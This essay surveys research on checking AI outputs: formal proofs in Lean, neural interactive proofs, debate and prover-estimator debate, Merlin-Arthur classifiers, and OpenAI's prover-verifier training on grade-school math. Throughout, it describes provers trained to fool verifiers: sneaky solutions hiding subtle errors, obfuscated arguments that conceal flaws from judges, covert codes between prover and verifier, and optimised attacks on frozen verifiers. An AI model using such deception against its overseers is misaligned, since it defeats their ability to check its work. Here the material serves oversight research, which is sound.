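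A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow those 249 pages to know that the formal theorems hold. But she has to read the theorems and their definitions, because Lean doesn't check whether they express the intended problem, and a slightly wrong definition can make a hard problem easy. She should also look for added axioms, since Lean accepts whatever follows from the assumptions in the code. This is the library problem again, but the part that needs human judgement is now usually much shorter than the proof.

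In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and cautioned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors, so those results still need expert readers. Similarly, when OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems that February in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

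### Verifiers that ask questions

A fixed check of a single message works only if the claim has a short proof, but a verifier that can ask unpredictable questions can also check some claims with no known short proof. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can show this by sending the relabelling, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that two graphs are not isomorphic.

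Suppose a prover claims that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so a prover that doesn't know the verifier's choice can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

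Complexity theorists call this an interactive proof. Hammond and Adam-Day use neural networks for both sides, so the verifier has to learn what to ask as well as when to accept. They compare several arrangements:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Claims an ideal verifier can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | One | The prover sends one message | NP: claims with short proofs |
| Neural interactive proof | One | The prover and verifier take turns | PSPACE: problems that need only moderate memory, however long they take |
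| Debate | Two, with opposite goals | The provers argue in front of the verifier | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover interactive proof | Two, with the same goal | The verifier questions them separately | NEXP: includes claims whose proofs are too long to read |

Questioning two provers separately adds power for the same reason that police interview suspects in different rooms. The provers can agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. The last column assumes ideal verifiers and provers with unlimited computing power. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that these theoretical strengths don't carry over to trained networks.

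Under the worst-case objective described above, the verifier minimises e₁ + e₀, where e₁ is its largest error on a true claim and e₀ its largest error on a false one. The prover minimises e₁ − e₀, so lowering e₁ helps both, but raising e₀ helps the prover and hurts the verifier. If e₁ is 0.1 and e₀ is 0.3, the verifier's loss is 0.4 and the prover's is −0.2. If the prover raises e₀ to 0.5 and e₁ stays the same, its own loss falls to −0.4 and the verifier's rises to 0.6.

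Repetition can turn validity, which requires only that e₁ + e₀ be below 1, into a strong standard. The verifier in the earlier example accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8. If it holds ten separate conversations and accepts a claim only if it would accept after every one, its chance of accepting a false claim falls to at most (5/8)¹⁰, which is below 1%.

Repeating the question helps only if the 5/8 bound holds in each conversation regardless of how earlier ones went, as it does when the risk comes from the verifier's random choices. A trained network is more likely to have a fixed blind spot, a false claim it accepts nearly every time, and asking about that claim ten times doesn't help. The worst-case objective is designed to catch such blind spots, because even one puts e₀ close to 1, however rare the claim is.

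### Experiments on graphs and code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on two tasks, though without some of the more advanced training methods that their theory recommends. In one, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of 7 to 11 points were isomorphic, using a dataset of 10,000 pairs. Each layer of a graph network passes information one step along the lines between points, so a network with few layers can use only information from near each point. The prover had five layers and the verifier two, and the dataset included many pairs of graphs that the verifier could not tell apart alone.

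With one prover and repeated questions, the verifier learned to classify the graph pairs almost perfectly. Accuracy did not improve under the other protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple questioning strategy. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. With a single message, the verifier can't ask anything, and with two provers the strategy is harder to learn.

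They also varied the size of the verifier and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. The trained prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn how to use the prover's answers, which is also when an untrusted prover would be worth having. However, the accuracy figures come from provers that trained alongside the verifier, and a new prover might find points that a two-layer network wrongly accepts as a match.

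In the other task, which was closer to a practical use, the verifier had to decide whether a program met its written specification. Hammond and Adam-Day took programming challenges with human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of two solutions to each. They kept the altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one of the challenge's tests. The typical bug changed about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. The provers and verifier exchanged messages of up to 150 words.

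Training ran for eight rounds of expert iteration, fine-tuning the models on their own successful conversations. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two interactive proof protocols gained the most, about 11% in accuracy, and outperformed the single-message game. To look for blind spots, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer of these than the lone verifier, and the version with two separately questioned provers had the fewest.

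Some of the 11% probably reflects a weak baseline. The lone verifier rejected too many programs from the start. Expert iteration then trained it only on conversations it had judged correctly, and because these were mostly rejections, it learned to reject even more. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this by replacing some of the verifier's decisions with the true answers during training. The lone verifier's accuracy then rose considerably, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols rose in some cases and fell in others.

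The evidence on blind spots was stronger, since the correction reduced persistent errors under every protocol, especially debate. But ten runs with familiar provers can find only the blind spots those provers happen to reach. The bugs also came from a model that wasn't trying to defeat the verifier, so the test doesn't cover a prover that writes the faulty program itself.

### Flaws that nobody can find

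In debate, a second prover looks for errors in the first prover's argument. In the recursive form, debater A answers a question and breaks the argument into smaller claims. Debater B disputes one of them, A breaks that claim down further, and the process repeats until a human judge can settle the remaining claim directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a large software change. B disputes the output of one function, and the argument narrows to a library that the function calls, then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

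This works only if B can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose, for example, that A claims 8,051 is prime, when it is 83 × 97. If 8,051 is not prime, it must have a factor from 2 to 89, so A divides these candidates into four ranges and claims that none of the ranges 2–22, 23–44, 45–66 and 67–89 contains a factor. Only the last claim is false. B can tell that something is wrong without knowing any factors, because if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 2,274. However, this calculation doesn't help B decide which range to dispute.

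For a four-digit number, B could try every candidate. If the number is the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each, the remainder test is still fast, but no practical method is known for finding the factors on an ordinary computer, so B has to guess. If each prime has 300 digits and every round has four ranges, it takes about 500 rounds to narrow the search to a single candidate, and random guesses will almost never lead to the factor. The judge therefore nearly always finds that the last candidate isn't a factor and sides with A.

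B could show the judge the remainder test as its own argument, but a model that recognises a wrong answer from patterns in its training may have nothing comparable to show. The judge also can't take B's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest B could say the same about every sound argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation*, B no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks the question into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too low, too high or about right. She breaks that subclaim down further in the next round, and human judgement settles the last subclaim.

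If Bob gives a claim probability p and Alice calls this too low, she earns 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. If she calls it too high, she loses 1 − p if the claim is true and earns p if it is false. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers. For example, if Bob says 0.6 and Alice says this is too low, she earns 0.4 if the claim is true and loses 0.6 if it is false. If the true chance is 0.6, her average gain is zero. She profits on average only when Bob is wrong in the direction she predicted.

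Before the last round, nobody has established which claims are true, so the protocol checks Bob's earlier probabilities against his later ones. It randomly marks each new subclaim true or false, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the claim above them would then hold. If Bob gave that claim a probability of 0.2 and his new probabilities imply 0.7, Alice gains 0.5 on average for having said 0.2 was too low.

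Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime and splits the candidate factors into ten ranges. Bob estimates that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely. He therefore gives each subclaim "no factor here" a probability of 0.9. He gives all ten holding together a probability of 0, which fits his estimate that the number isn't prime. Alice can pick any range and claim that 0.9 is too low. If she can't locate the factor either, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

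Alice no longer gains by hiding the flaw, because she would have to find it herself to exploit Bob's uncertainty. Bob only needs to give the subclaims probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are true. The proof shows that such probabilities exist for any Alice.

This puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose the number really is prime and Bob makes the same estimates. Alice can correctly call 0.9 too low, but she earns only 0.1. If there is another round, Bob can spread his 0.1 of doubt over ten smaller ranges, so she can earn only 0.01. It is therefore hard to tell an honest argument of this type from an obfuscated one by looking at Alice's payoff.

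The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on every subclaim being true. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. A proof with 120 steps fails if any one step fails. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each step has only a 1/120 chance of error but the proof fails every time, so ρ is 120.

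By comparison, a review might cover 120 medical studies, 80 of which find that a drug works. Overturning the majority takes 20 reversals, so each of the 80 must have a one in four chance of being wrong, and ρ is only 4. ρ would still be 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions.

### What the guarantee requires

If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument has stability ρ, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, where d is the depth of the debate. Later rounds carry higher stakes, so when Bob's estimates eventually conflict with human judgement, Alice gains more than she lost earlier. At a depth of three, the guaranteed minimum is 1/16 for ρ = 2 but only 1/10,000 for ρ = 10.

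The soundness guarantee holds even if arguments are unstable and Alice doesn't know the answers. For every Alice there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to her share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin η. With ρ = 2 and a depth of three, an Alice who is right 70% of the time can't average much more than 0.044, while an honest one earns at least 0.0625 on suitable questions. Trainers could therefore judge from her payoff whether training had succeeded. The protocol will tend to reject true claims that have only unstable arguments, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

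The promise that Bob needs only "comparable" effort to Alice is weaker than it sounds. The bound on his size is proportional to q × 2³ᑫ × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question in bits. With five subclaims per round, a depth of three, ρ = 2 and a guarantee that Alice is right on more than 90% of questions, the formula gives about a trillion times n, before a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. A trained Bob might be far smaller than this upper limit, but the bound is not evidence that a Bob of practical size exists.

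The proof also does not provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, and if those were available, the debate would be unnecessary. The construction shows that a suitable Bob exists, but experiments are needed to learn whether ordinary training would find one.

A July 2026 revision reports that the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and credits three newly added authors with finding and fixing the error. The corrected result still holds only on average over questions, and it assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation* lists systematic human error as an open problem.

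Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that fail the stability requirement, since one bad step ruins them, but they are also the arguments that a fixed checker handles best. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Neither method suits a plain-language argument whose steps must all be right, like the solution to the library problem, until somebody formalises it.

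## Experiments with small networks: attacking a frozen verifier

When nobody can write down the checking rule, the verifier has to learn one, and researchers then have to find out what it learned. Accuracy during training is a poor guide because the verifier may be relying on an unintended cue in the prover's messages. The prover's training will eventually remove that cue, but the verifier can switch to another if one has appeared by then. Its accuracy could therefore stay high throughout training even if it never checks a proof.

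The frozen-verifier test fixes the verifier's weights, so the verifier can no longer adapt to the prover. Anil and colleagues attack it both by training the prover further and by optimising messages directly. To optimise a message, they start from the one the prover would have sent about a particular input and adjust its numbers with the L-BFGS optimiser for up to 300 steps.

These attacks match the two orders of play in which every equilibrium is complete and sound. A prover trained against the frozen verifier commits to its strategy before it sees the instance, whereas the optimiser sees the instance first. Optimising messages is usually the stronger attack, because the optimiser only has to find a message that fools the verifier on one input, while a prover network needs one set of weights that works on every input. Both attacks use the verifier's internal gradients, which an outsider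 would not normally have. But they search by gradually improving on a starting point, so they can get stuck on a message that nearly works and miss a false proof elsewhere.

### A channel with 16 messages

Anil and colleagues first ran the test on small networks they had trained on the erasure channel, now with 16 possible messages. Message 1 was still a proof that the prover couldn't forge, while 14 of the others could accompany either input, like the earlier blank. The verifier got five updates for each prover update, in keeping with the mathematical proof's assumption that the verifier learns faster. After about 400 iterations, it accepted only message 1.

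For comparison, a second pair trained cooperatively, with the prover rewarded for correct answers on both inputs. Both verifiers were then tested against both attacks. The adversarially trained verifier accepted every true claim and rejected every false one, while the cooperatively trained verifier accepted every claim. That result would be expected if the cooperative pair had settled on a code for "yes", such as message 7, that a prover can send on either input.

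The scores make the evidence look stronger than it is. The task contains only one false claim, that an input of 0 is a 1, so a verifier with a settled rule will almost always score either 0 or 1 on false claims. Anil and colleagues also kept training until the frozen verifier had perfect scores. The result shows that training can reach a sound rule on this task, but not how reliably it does.

### Looking for a plus

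Their second task, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 × 10 pixels, each pixel red or blue. Every image contains exactly one plus shape, three pixels wide and three high, and the prover always argues that the plus is blue. (The paper's text makes red the "yes" class, but its figures show a prover defending blue.)

The prover sees the whole image and sends 32 numbers that steer four windows, each half as wide and half as high as the image. The verifier bases its answer on a weighted sum of the pixels in the windows. The four windows could cover the whole image, but a weighted sum can't detect a plus whose position is unknown. The verifier needs the prover to move a window so that the blue plus, if there is one, appears where the weights can detect it.

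The networks learned to do this. When an image contained a blue plus, the prover sent its location, and the plus consistently appeared at the same spot in one of the windows. When there was no blue plus, the prover pointed to the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier's design already made messages work as locations, so training added the check on what was there.

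The adversarially trained verifier accepted every true claim under both attacks. It rejected all false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. The cooperatively trained verifier again accepted every false claim. Anil and colleagues don't describe the code this pair had learned, but one would be easy to set up. For example, a window that moves off the edge of the image shows a uniform blank, which a pair could use to mean "yes".

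The paper's tables label these scores "Precision", which can't be right. A verifier with a recall of 1.0 accepts every true claim, so its precision must be above 0, and at least 0.5 if there are equal numbers of true and false claims. The captions refer to specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which would be 0 for a verifier that accepts everything. The distinction hardly matters for the adversarially trained verifier, because on a balanced set a specificity of 0.99 with perfect recall also means a precision of about 0.99.

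A more serious problem is that 0.99 is a best case. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four training runs. Using the same attack to choose the verifier and to score it doesn't give a fair estimate of its performance, though attacking many candidates is a sensible way to choose a verifier for use. A fair estimate would require new images and preferably a different attack. The scores of the other three runs would also help, since scores around 0.95 would suggest that training is dependable, and scores around 0.5 would suggest that the best run was lucky.

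A much stronger test seems possible for this verifier. The message affects the answer only through the positions of four windows, and each window contributes separately to a weighted sum. One could therefore try each window at every point on a fine grid over the image, find where it contributes most to a "yes", and combine the four best positions. The result would be nearly the most convincing message any prover could send about that image. If the verifier's output were still "no", it would be sound on that image against practically every prover, not just those that gradient methods find. This kind of search is rarely feasible for larger verifiers.

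Two training aids connect the experiment to the theory. Anil and colleagues addressed the coordination problem by first training the prover to recognise the colour of the plus, to about 80% accuracy, so that its early messages would carry some information and the verifier would be less likely to ignore them. Later, whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, they gave the prover more updates for each verifier update, up to 15. A prover that adapts this quickly is close to the follower in a game where the verifier leads. They describe such aids as useful for speed and consistency but not essential.

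### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Both tasks have a perfect checking rule that the verifier can learn, but most classification problems don't, at least when the prover can show only a small part of the input. A few pixels of a handwritten 4, for example, may fit a 9 just as well. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines what one can conclude about a verifier that is only mostly complete and mostly sound.

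The verifier, Arthur, is a classifier that sees only a few pixels from each image. One of two provers chooses the pixels. Merlin is rewarded when Arthur outputs the correct class, and Morgana when Arthur outputs a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't identify the prover, and Arthur can answer "Don't know". Completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's pixels. Soundness is the share for which Arthur doesn't output a wrong class from Morgana's pixels, so "Don't know" counts as a success.

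Neither prover can invent a message, because every pixel comes from the real image. They can deceive only by choosing which pixels to show, but that choice can still act as a code. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of sorting pictures into boats and islands, where sea and sky are equally common in both classes. If Merlin shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, Arthur will always be right, although the patches themselves reveal nothing about the class. Once Morgana joins in and shows sky for a boat, Arthur does better to abstain on both sea and sky, and Merlin has to show part of the boat.

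The same pattern appeared in MNIST images of handwritten digits. When Merlin and Arthur trained on five digits without Morgana, the error rate stayed low even with so few pixels that they carried little information about the digit. When training included Morgana, and Arthur was wrong on fewer than 5% of Morgana's selections, the error rate rose as the number of pixels fell. This higher error rate more accurately reflects how much a few pixels can show.

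Wäldchen and colleagues demonstrated the code in an experiment with census records. They trained Arthur to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one entry from each record, and penalised Merlin for showing the entry for sex. Without any reward for soundness, Merlin learned to show education for men and weekly working hours for women, so Arthur could go by which entry appeared, almost regardless of its value. When training also required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, about chance level.

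This experiment excluded the entries for marital status and family relationship. When they were included and the larger penalty was used, Merlin mostly showed the relationship entry, and Arthur was right 71% of the time. Soundness didn't prevent this, nor should it have, because an entry such as "husband" is evidence of sex, whether or not an employer is allowed to use it.

### How much the shown pixels reveal

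Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative Merlin's choices are with a version of precision. Merlin selects pixels from an image, and some share of all the images containing exactly those pixels belong to the same class as the original. Precision is the average of that share over all starting images. If it is 1, the pixels determine the class, whoever chose them. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 means the pixels may reveal nothing about the class.

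For most data, nobody can calculate this directly, because a selection large enough to be informative will usually occur in only one image of the collection. The main theorem instead gives a lower bound in terms of errors that one can measure:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

ε_c is the completeness error and ε_s is the soundness error, each measured on the class where it is higher. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The other two quantities, κ and α, describe ways low error rates can be misleading.

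The first, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. Suppose one class consists of six pictures that each show a different fish, plus one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, plus one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur classifies accordingly. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can mislead Arthur only on the two pictures that show six items, so both errors are 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help identify the class, and the precision is 0.5. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, both errors would fall to 1% and the precision would still be 0.5. κ is 6 in the original example and 99 in the larger one.

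The second, α, compares how often Morgana finds a misleading selection with how often Merlin finds the same kind of selection where that selection is honest. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which Morgana must solve the subset-sum problem from the introduction. Every image in one class has only a few bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed target. Each has a partner in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin only has to show all the bright pixels, and Arthur adds them up. Morgana has to find a selection in the partner image that reaches the target to fool Arthur. If Morgana can't, soundness looks perfect even though Merlin's pixels occur equally often in both classes.

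The bound is sensitive to the ratio κ/α. For two classes of equal size, with a completeness error of 5% and a soundness error of 1%, it guarantees a precision of 0.94 if the ratio is 1, 0.85 if it is 10, and only 0.44 if it is 100. The last figure is below the 0.5 that uninformative pixels would give. Wäldchen and colleagues can't calculate κ for realistic data, but they conjecture that a dataset with a large κ would be hard for Merlin to exploit because finding the right features would take too much computation.

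The ratio α is easier to control, since one can give Morgana at least as much computing power as Merlin. Morgana can even be perfect on small tables. There are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 entries from a census record of 14, so a program can try them all. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use their own Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier. The result would mean little if the company's Merlin had been much more powerful than the auditor's Morgana.

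They checked the bound on pairs of digits, such as 2 and 4, using selections small enough to recur in several images. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was close to the measured precision for larger selections but far too low for very small ones. This supports the assumption that κ and α are moderate for these digits, but it is a narrow test.

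The theorem doesn't assume that training has reached an equilibrium, which gives it a practical advantage over the results of Anil and colleagues. It applies to any snapshot of Arthur, Merlin and Morgana with measured errors, which is useful when the networks drift between completeness and soundness as they train.

In one version of the digit experiment, Merlin was a network but Morgana was an optimiser that attacked each image separately, which made the direct attack on messages part of training. When Arthur is sound, nothing a Morgana network tries succeeds, and its training can diverge. If Arthur later develops a weakness, the network takes a while to recover, whereas an optimiser can find the weakness at once.

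### From pixels to concepts

Pixel selections scale badly and explain little. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three players but has them exchange concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well text fits an image, to rate each image against 10,000 concepts. Merlin and Morgana each pick 32 of these ratings, and Arthur classifies the image from the selection alone. For computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, another pretrained encoder supplies the concepts and the provers pick 12.

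The table compares this system with a pixel-based version and with an ordinary image classifier that sees everything. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | Ordinary classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (drawn scenes, 3 classes) | 96.6 | 99.99 | 98.9 | 100 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (drawn scenes, 7 classes) | 97.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 100 | 98.7 |
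| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-1k (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic (photographs, logical rules) | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 65.8 |

The soundness figures mean little without the completeness figures, because an Arthur that always answered "Don't know" would have a soundness of 100%. On ImageNet, the pixel-based Arthur has a soundness of 99.7% but recognises barely a third of the images from Merlin's pixels.

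Moving to concepts greatly raises completeness on photographs, but much of the gain probably comes from CLIP, which was trained on a vast collection of captioned images. An ordinary nonlinear classifier using CLIP-based concepts, with no provers, reaches 79.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% on ImageNet. The game scores four points higher on one and two points lower on the other, though the comparison is loose because the classifier received a sparser set of concept scores. The encoder is also outside the game, so if CLIP gives a picture of a bowl a high score for "mug", Merlin can pass that score on and Arthur cannot check it.

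Turan and colleagues use the information bound as motivation but don't calculate it. CLIP's ratings are continuous, so two images almost never share the same values, and the precision of a selection can't be estimated from data. For ImageNet, the bound would guarantee no information anyway. The paper tests one class at a time against all the others, and with 1,000 equally common classes, membership in a given class has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits. The bound is therefore above zero only if the theorem guarantees a precision above 99.9%. With a completeness of 67%, the theorem can't guarantee a precision above about 67% for a typical class, even if soundness is perfect.

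They also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts, using drawn scenes in which an irrelevant feature, such as a grey cube, was associated with one class in training but not in testing. When every training image contained the shortcut, the game gave no clear benefit. On the three-class version, Arthur scored 94.2% on clean test images, and an ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts scored 95.0%. Adding 105 clean images to the training data raised Arthur's score to 97.1%, while the ordinary classifier stayed at 94.8%.

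One would expect this, because Morgana can show only what is in the training images. If grey cubes never appear with the wrong class, showing one never misleads Arthur, but a few images where they do are enough for Morgana to exploit. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a related result, that when errors are low and κ and α are moderate, a feature Merlin shows is usually either informative or misrepresented by the dataset.

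The near-perfect soundness scores also depend on the attacker. Turan and colleagues say that their figures measure robustness to the kind of Morgana they trained, not to the worst possible selection of concepts. That Morgana may have been weaker than it appears, because it learned from soft selections, which give every concept some weight, while Arthur learned from hard selections of exactly 12 or 32 concepts. A misleading soft selection can stop working when only the concepts with the largest weights are kept. A new Morgana trained against a frozen Arthur, or an optimiser that searched over hard selections for each image, would be a stronger attacker.

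## Experiments with language models: training a prover to defend wrong solutions

In the small-network experiments, the prover could only point to part of an image or choose which entries of a record to show. A language model writes its whole message, so the message can also contain false statements, skip steps or misinterpret the question. Kirchner and colleagues used a method they call checkability training to test whether adversarial training still makes a verifier more reliable under these conditions.

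### How checkability training works

The problems come from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT so that a shortage of data would not limit training. Some of the generated answers may be wrong, but verifiers trained on the generated problems reached similar test accuracy to those trained on real ones.

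They then split the problems randomly in half, using one half to train the prover and the other to train the verifier. Without the split, the verifier could memorise the answers to the prover's problems and reject wrong solutions without reading them.

Both models belong to the GPT-4 family and had some light training on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. The company's own summary, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives the gap between them as about a factor of 1,000 in pretraining compute. Training proceeds in rounds, each with two phases:

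1. **Verifier phase.** A fresh copy of the small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In round 0, all the solutions come from the prover as it was before any of this training. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of every earlier round replace some of them, in equal shares.
2. **Prover phase.** The verifier's weights stay fixed, and a fresh copy of the large model learns by reinforcement to write solutions that earn a high reward. The helpful and sneaky roles share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions.

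Every round uses the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of verifier training, so only the mixture of solutions changes between rounds. If a later verifier is harder to fool, longer training can't be the reason. Each sneaky prover also starts afresh, so it has to learn how to deceive the verifier from scratch. An attacker who began with the previous round's sneaky prover might succeed sooner.

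This procedure only approximates the game in which the verifier leads. The prover adapts to a fixed verifier over thousands of steps, but the verifier is trained on the replies of past provers, and this training doesn't account for how the next prover will adapt to it.

### The verifier's comparison loss

The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any positive or negative number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct (z₊) and one incorrect (z₋), by minimising:

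loss = average of −log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λ × average of V(x, z)²

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which turns a difference in scores into a probability, and λ is a small constant. (The formula in the paper lacks the first minus sign. Minimising it as printed would teach the verifier to prefer incorrect solutions.)

If the correct solution scores 1.2 and the incorrect one 0.2, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the first term is 0.31 using natural logarithms. Swapping the scores would raise it to 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the first term unchanged, so the second term keeps scores near zero.

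A verifier trained in this way learns to rank solutions, and its score is not a probability of correctness. Even if every solution to a problem is wrong, one of them ranks first. The experiments therefore mostly test whether wrong solutions score as high as right ones, and don't measure how many wrong solutions a verifier would accept at a fixed threshold. In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues saw similar dynamics with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which trains a verifier to output probabilities.

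### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues compared three ways of combining the verifier's score with the known answer. In the table, the verifier has scored four solutions to one problem at 2, 1, 0 and −1, and each row shows what the prover would earn for one of them.

| Solution | Score | Signed relative convincingness: helpful | Signed relative convincingness: sneaky | Correctness-gated convincingness: helpful | Correctness-gated convincingness: sneaky | Score alone |
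|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Signed relative convincingness subtracts the group's average score, here 0.5, from each solution's score. If a solution scores above the average, its reward is the difference when it fits the role and minus the difference when it doesn't. A solution that scores at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it fits the role.

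This flat penalty violates a condition of the theorem about verifier-leading equilibria: every solution that fits the role must earn more than every solution that doesn't. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0 earns −1, while an incorrect one that scores 1 earns −0.5. Kirchner and colleagues violated the condition on purpose, to prioritize being convincing over fitting the role, and this reward improved legibility the most.

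Correctness-gated convincingness follows the theory more closely. The reward is the verifier's score if the solution fits the role, and otherwise a constant −2, which is lower than the verifier's scores in practice.

The last reward for the prover is the score alone, with no roles. It does not use the correct answers, although the verifier still needs them for its own training. Kirchner and colleagues call repeated rounds of this "iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

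### From many errors to one

The main run used signed relative convincingness and a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute. Within each round, both provers' scores rose steadily. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose too, but fell towards the end of the round, perhaps because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote incorrect solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and Kirchner and colleagues then stopped the round.

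As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover took longer to become deceptive, needing more training steps before fewer than 10% of its solutions were correct. OpenAI explains that each round's deceptive solutions go into the next verifier's training data, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find a new one.

A published sample from round 0 illustrates these tricks. In the problem, John spends 45 minutes on one exam and twice as long on a second, and has three hours for all three exams. The sneaky solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33, which leaves 33 minutes for the third exam. The correct answer is 45 minutes. Almost every line after the first two is wrong, yet the verifier gave the solution a high score.

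In a sample from late in round 3, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution's only error is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, which it rounds up to four gallons, making each share $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each share is $75.

OpenAI also shows two sneaky solutions to the same problem. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculates that Shawna is 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. In round 3, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first should have multiplied by 3 instead of 5. A verifier that only checked arithmetic would catch the round 1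 solution but miss the round 3 solution, just as it would miss the error in the library solution.

These are selected examples, and not all the later ones are subtle. In another sample from late in round 3, the problem is to find how many trees Bart must cut down if each yields 75 logs and he burns 5 logs a day from November 1 to February 28. The solution gives November 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67, and arrives at 17 trees instead of the correct 8. The verifier also gave this solution a high score, so at that stage it could still miss crude errors.

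Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose from round to round, but the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low. So the typical solution still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, but the reasoning around it became sounder. GPT-4 is presumably much more capable than the small verifier, so this doesn't show that the verifier could have found the flaw.

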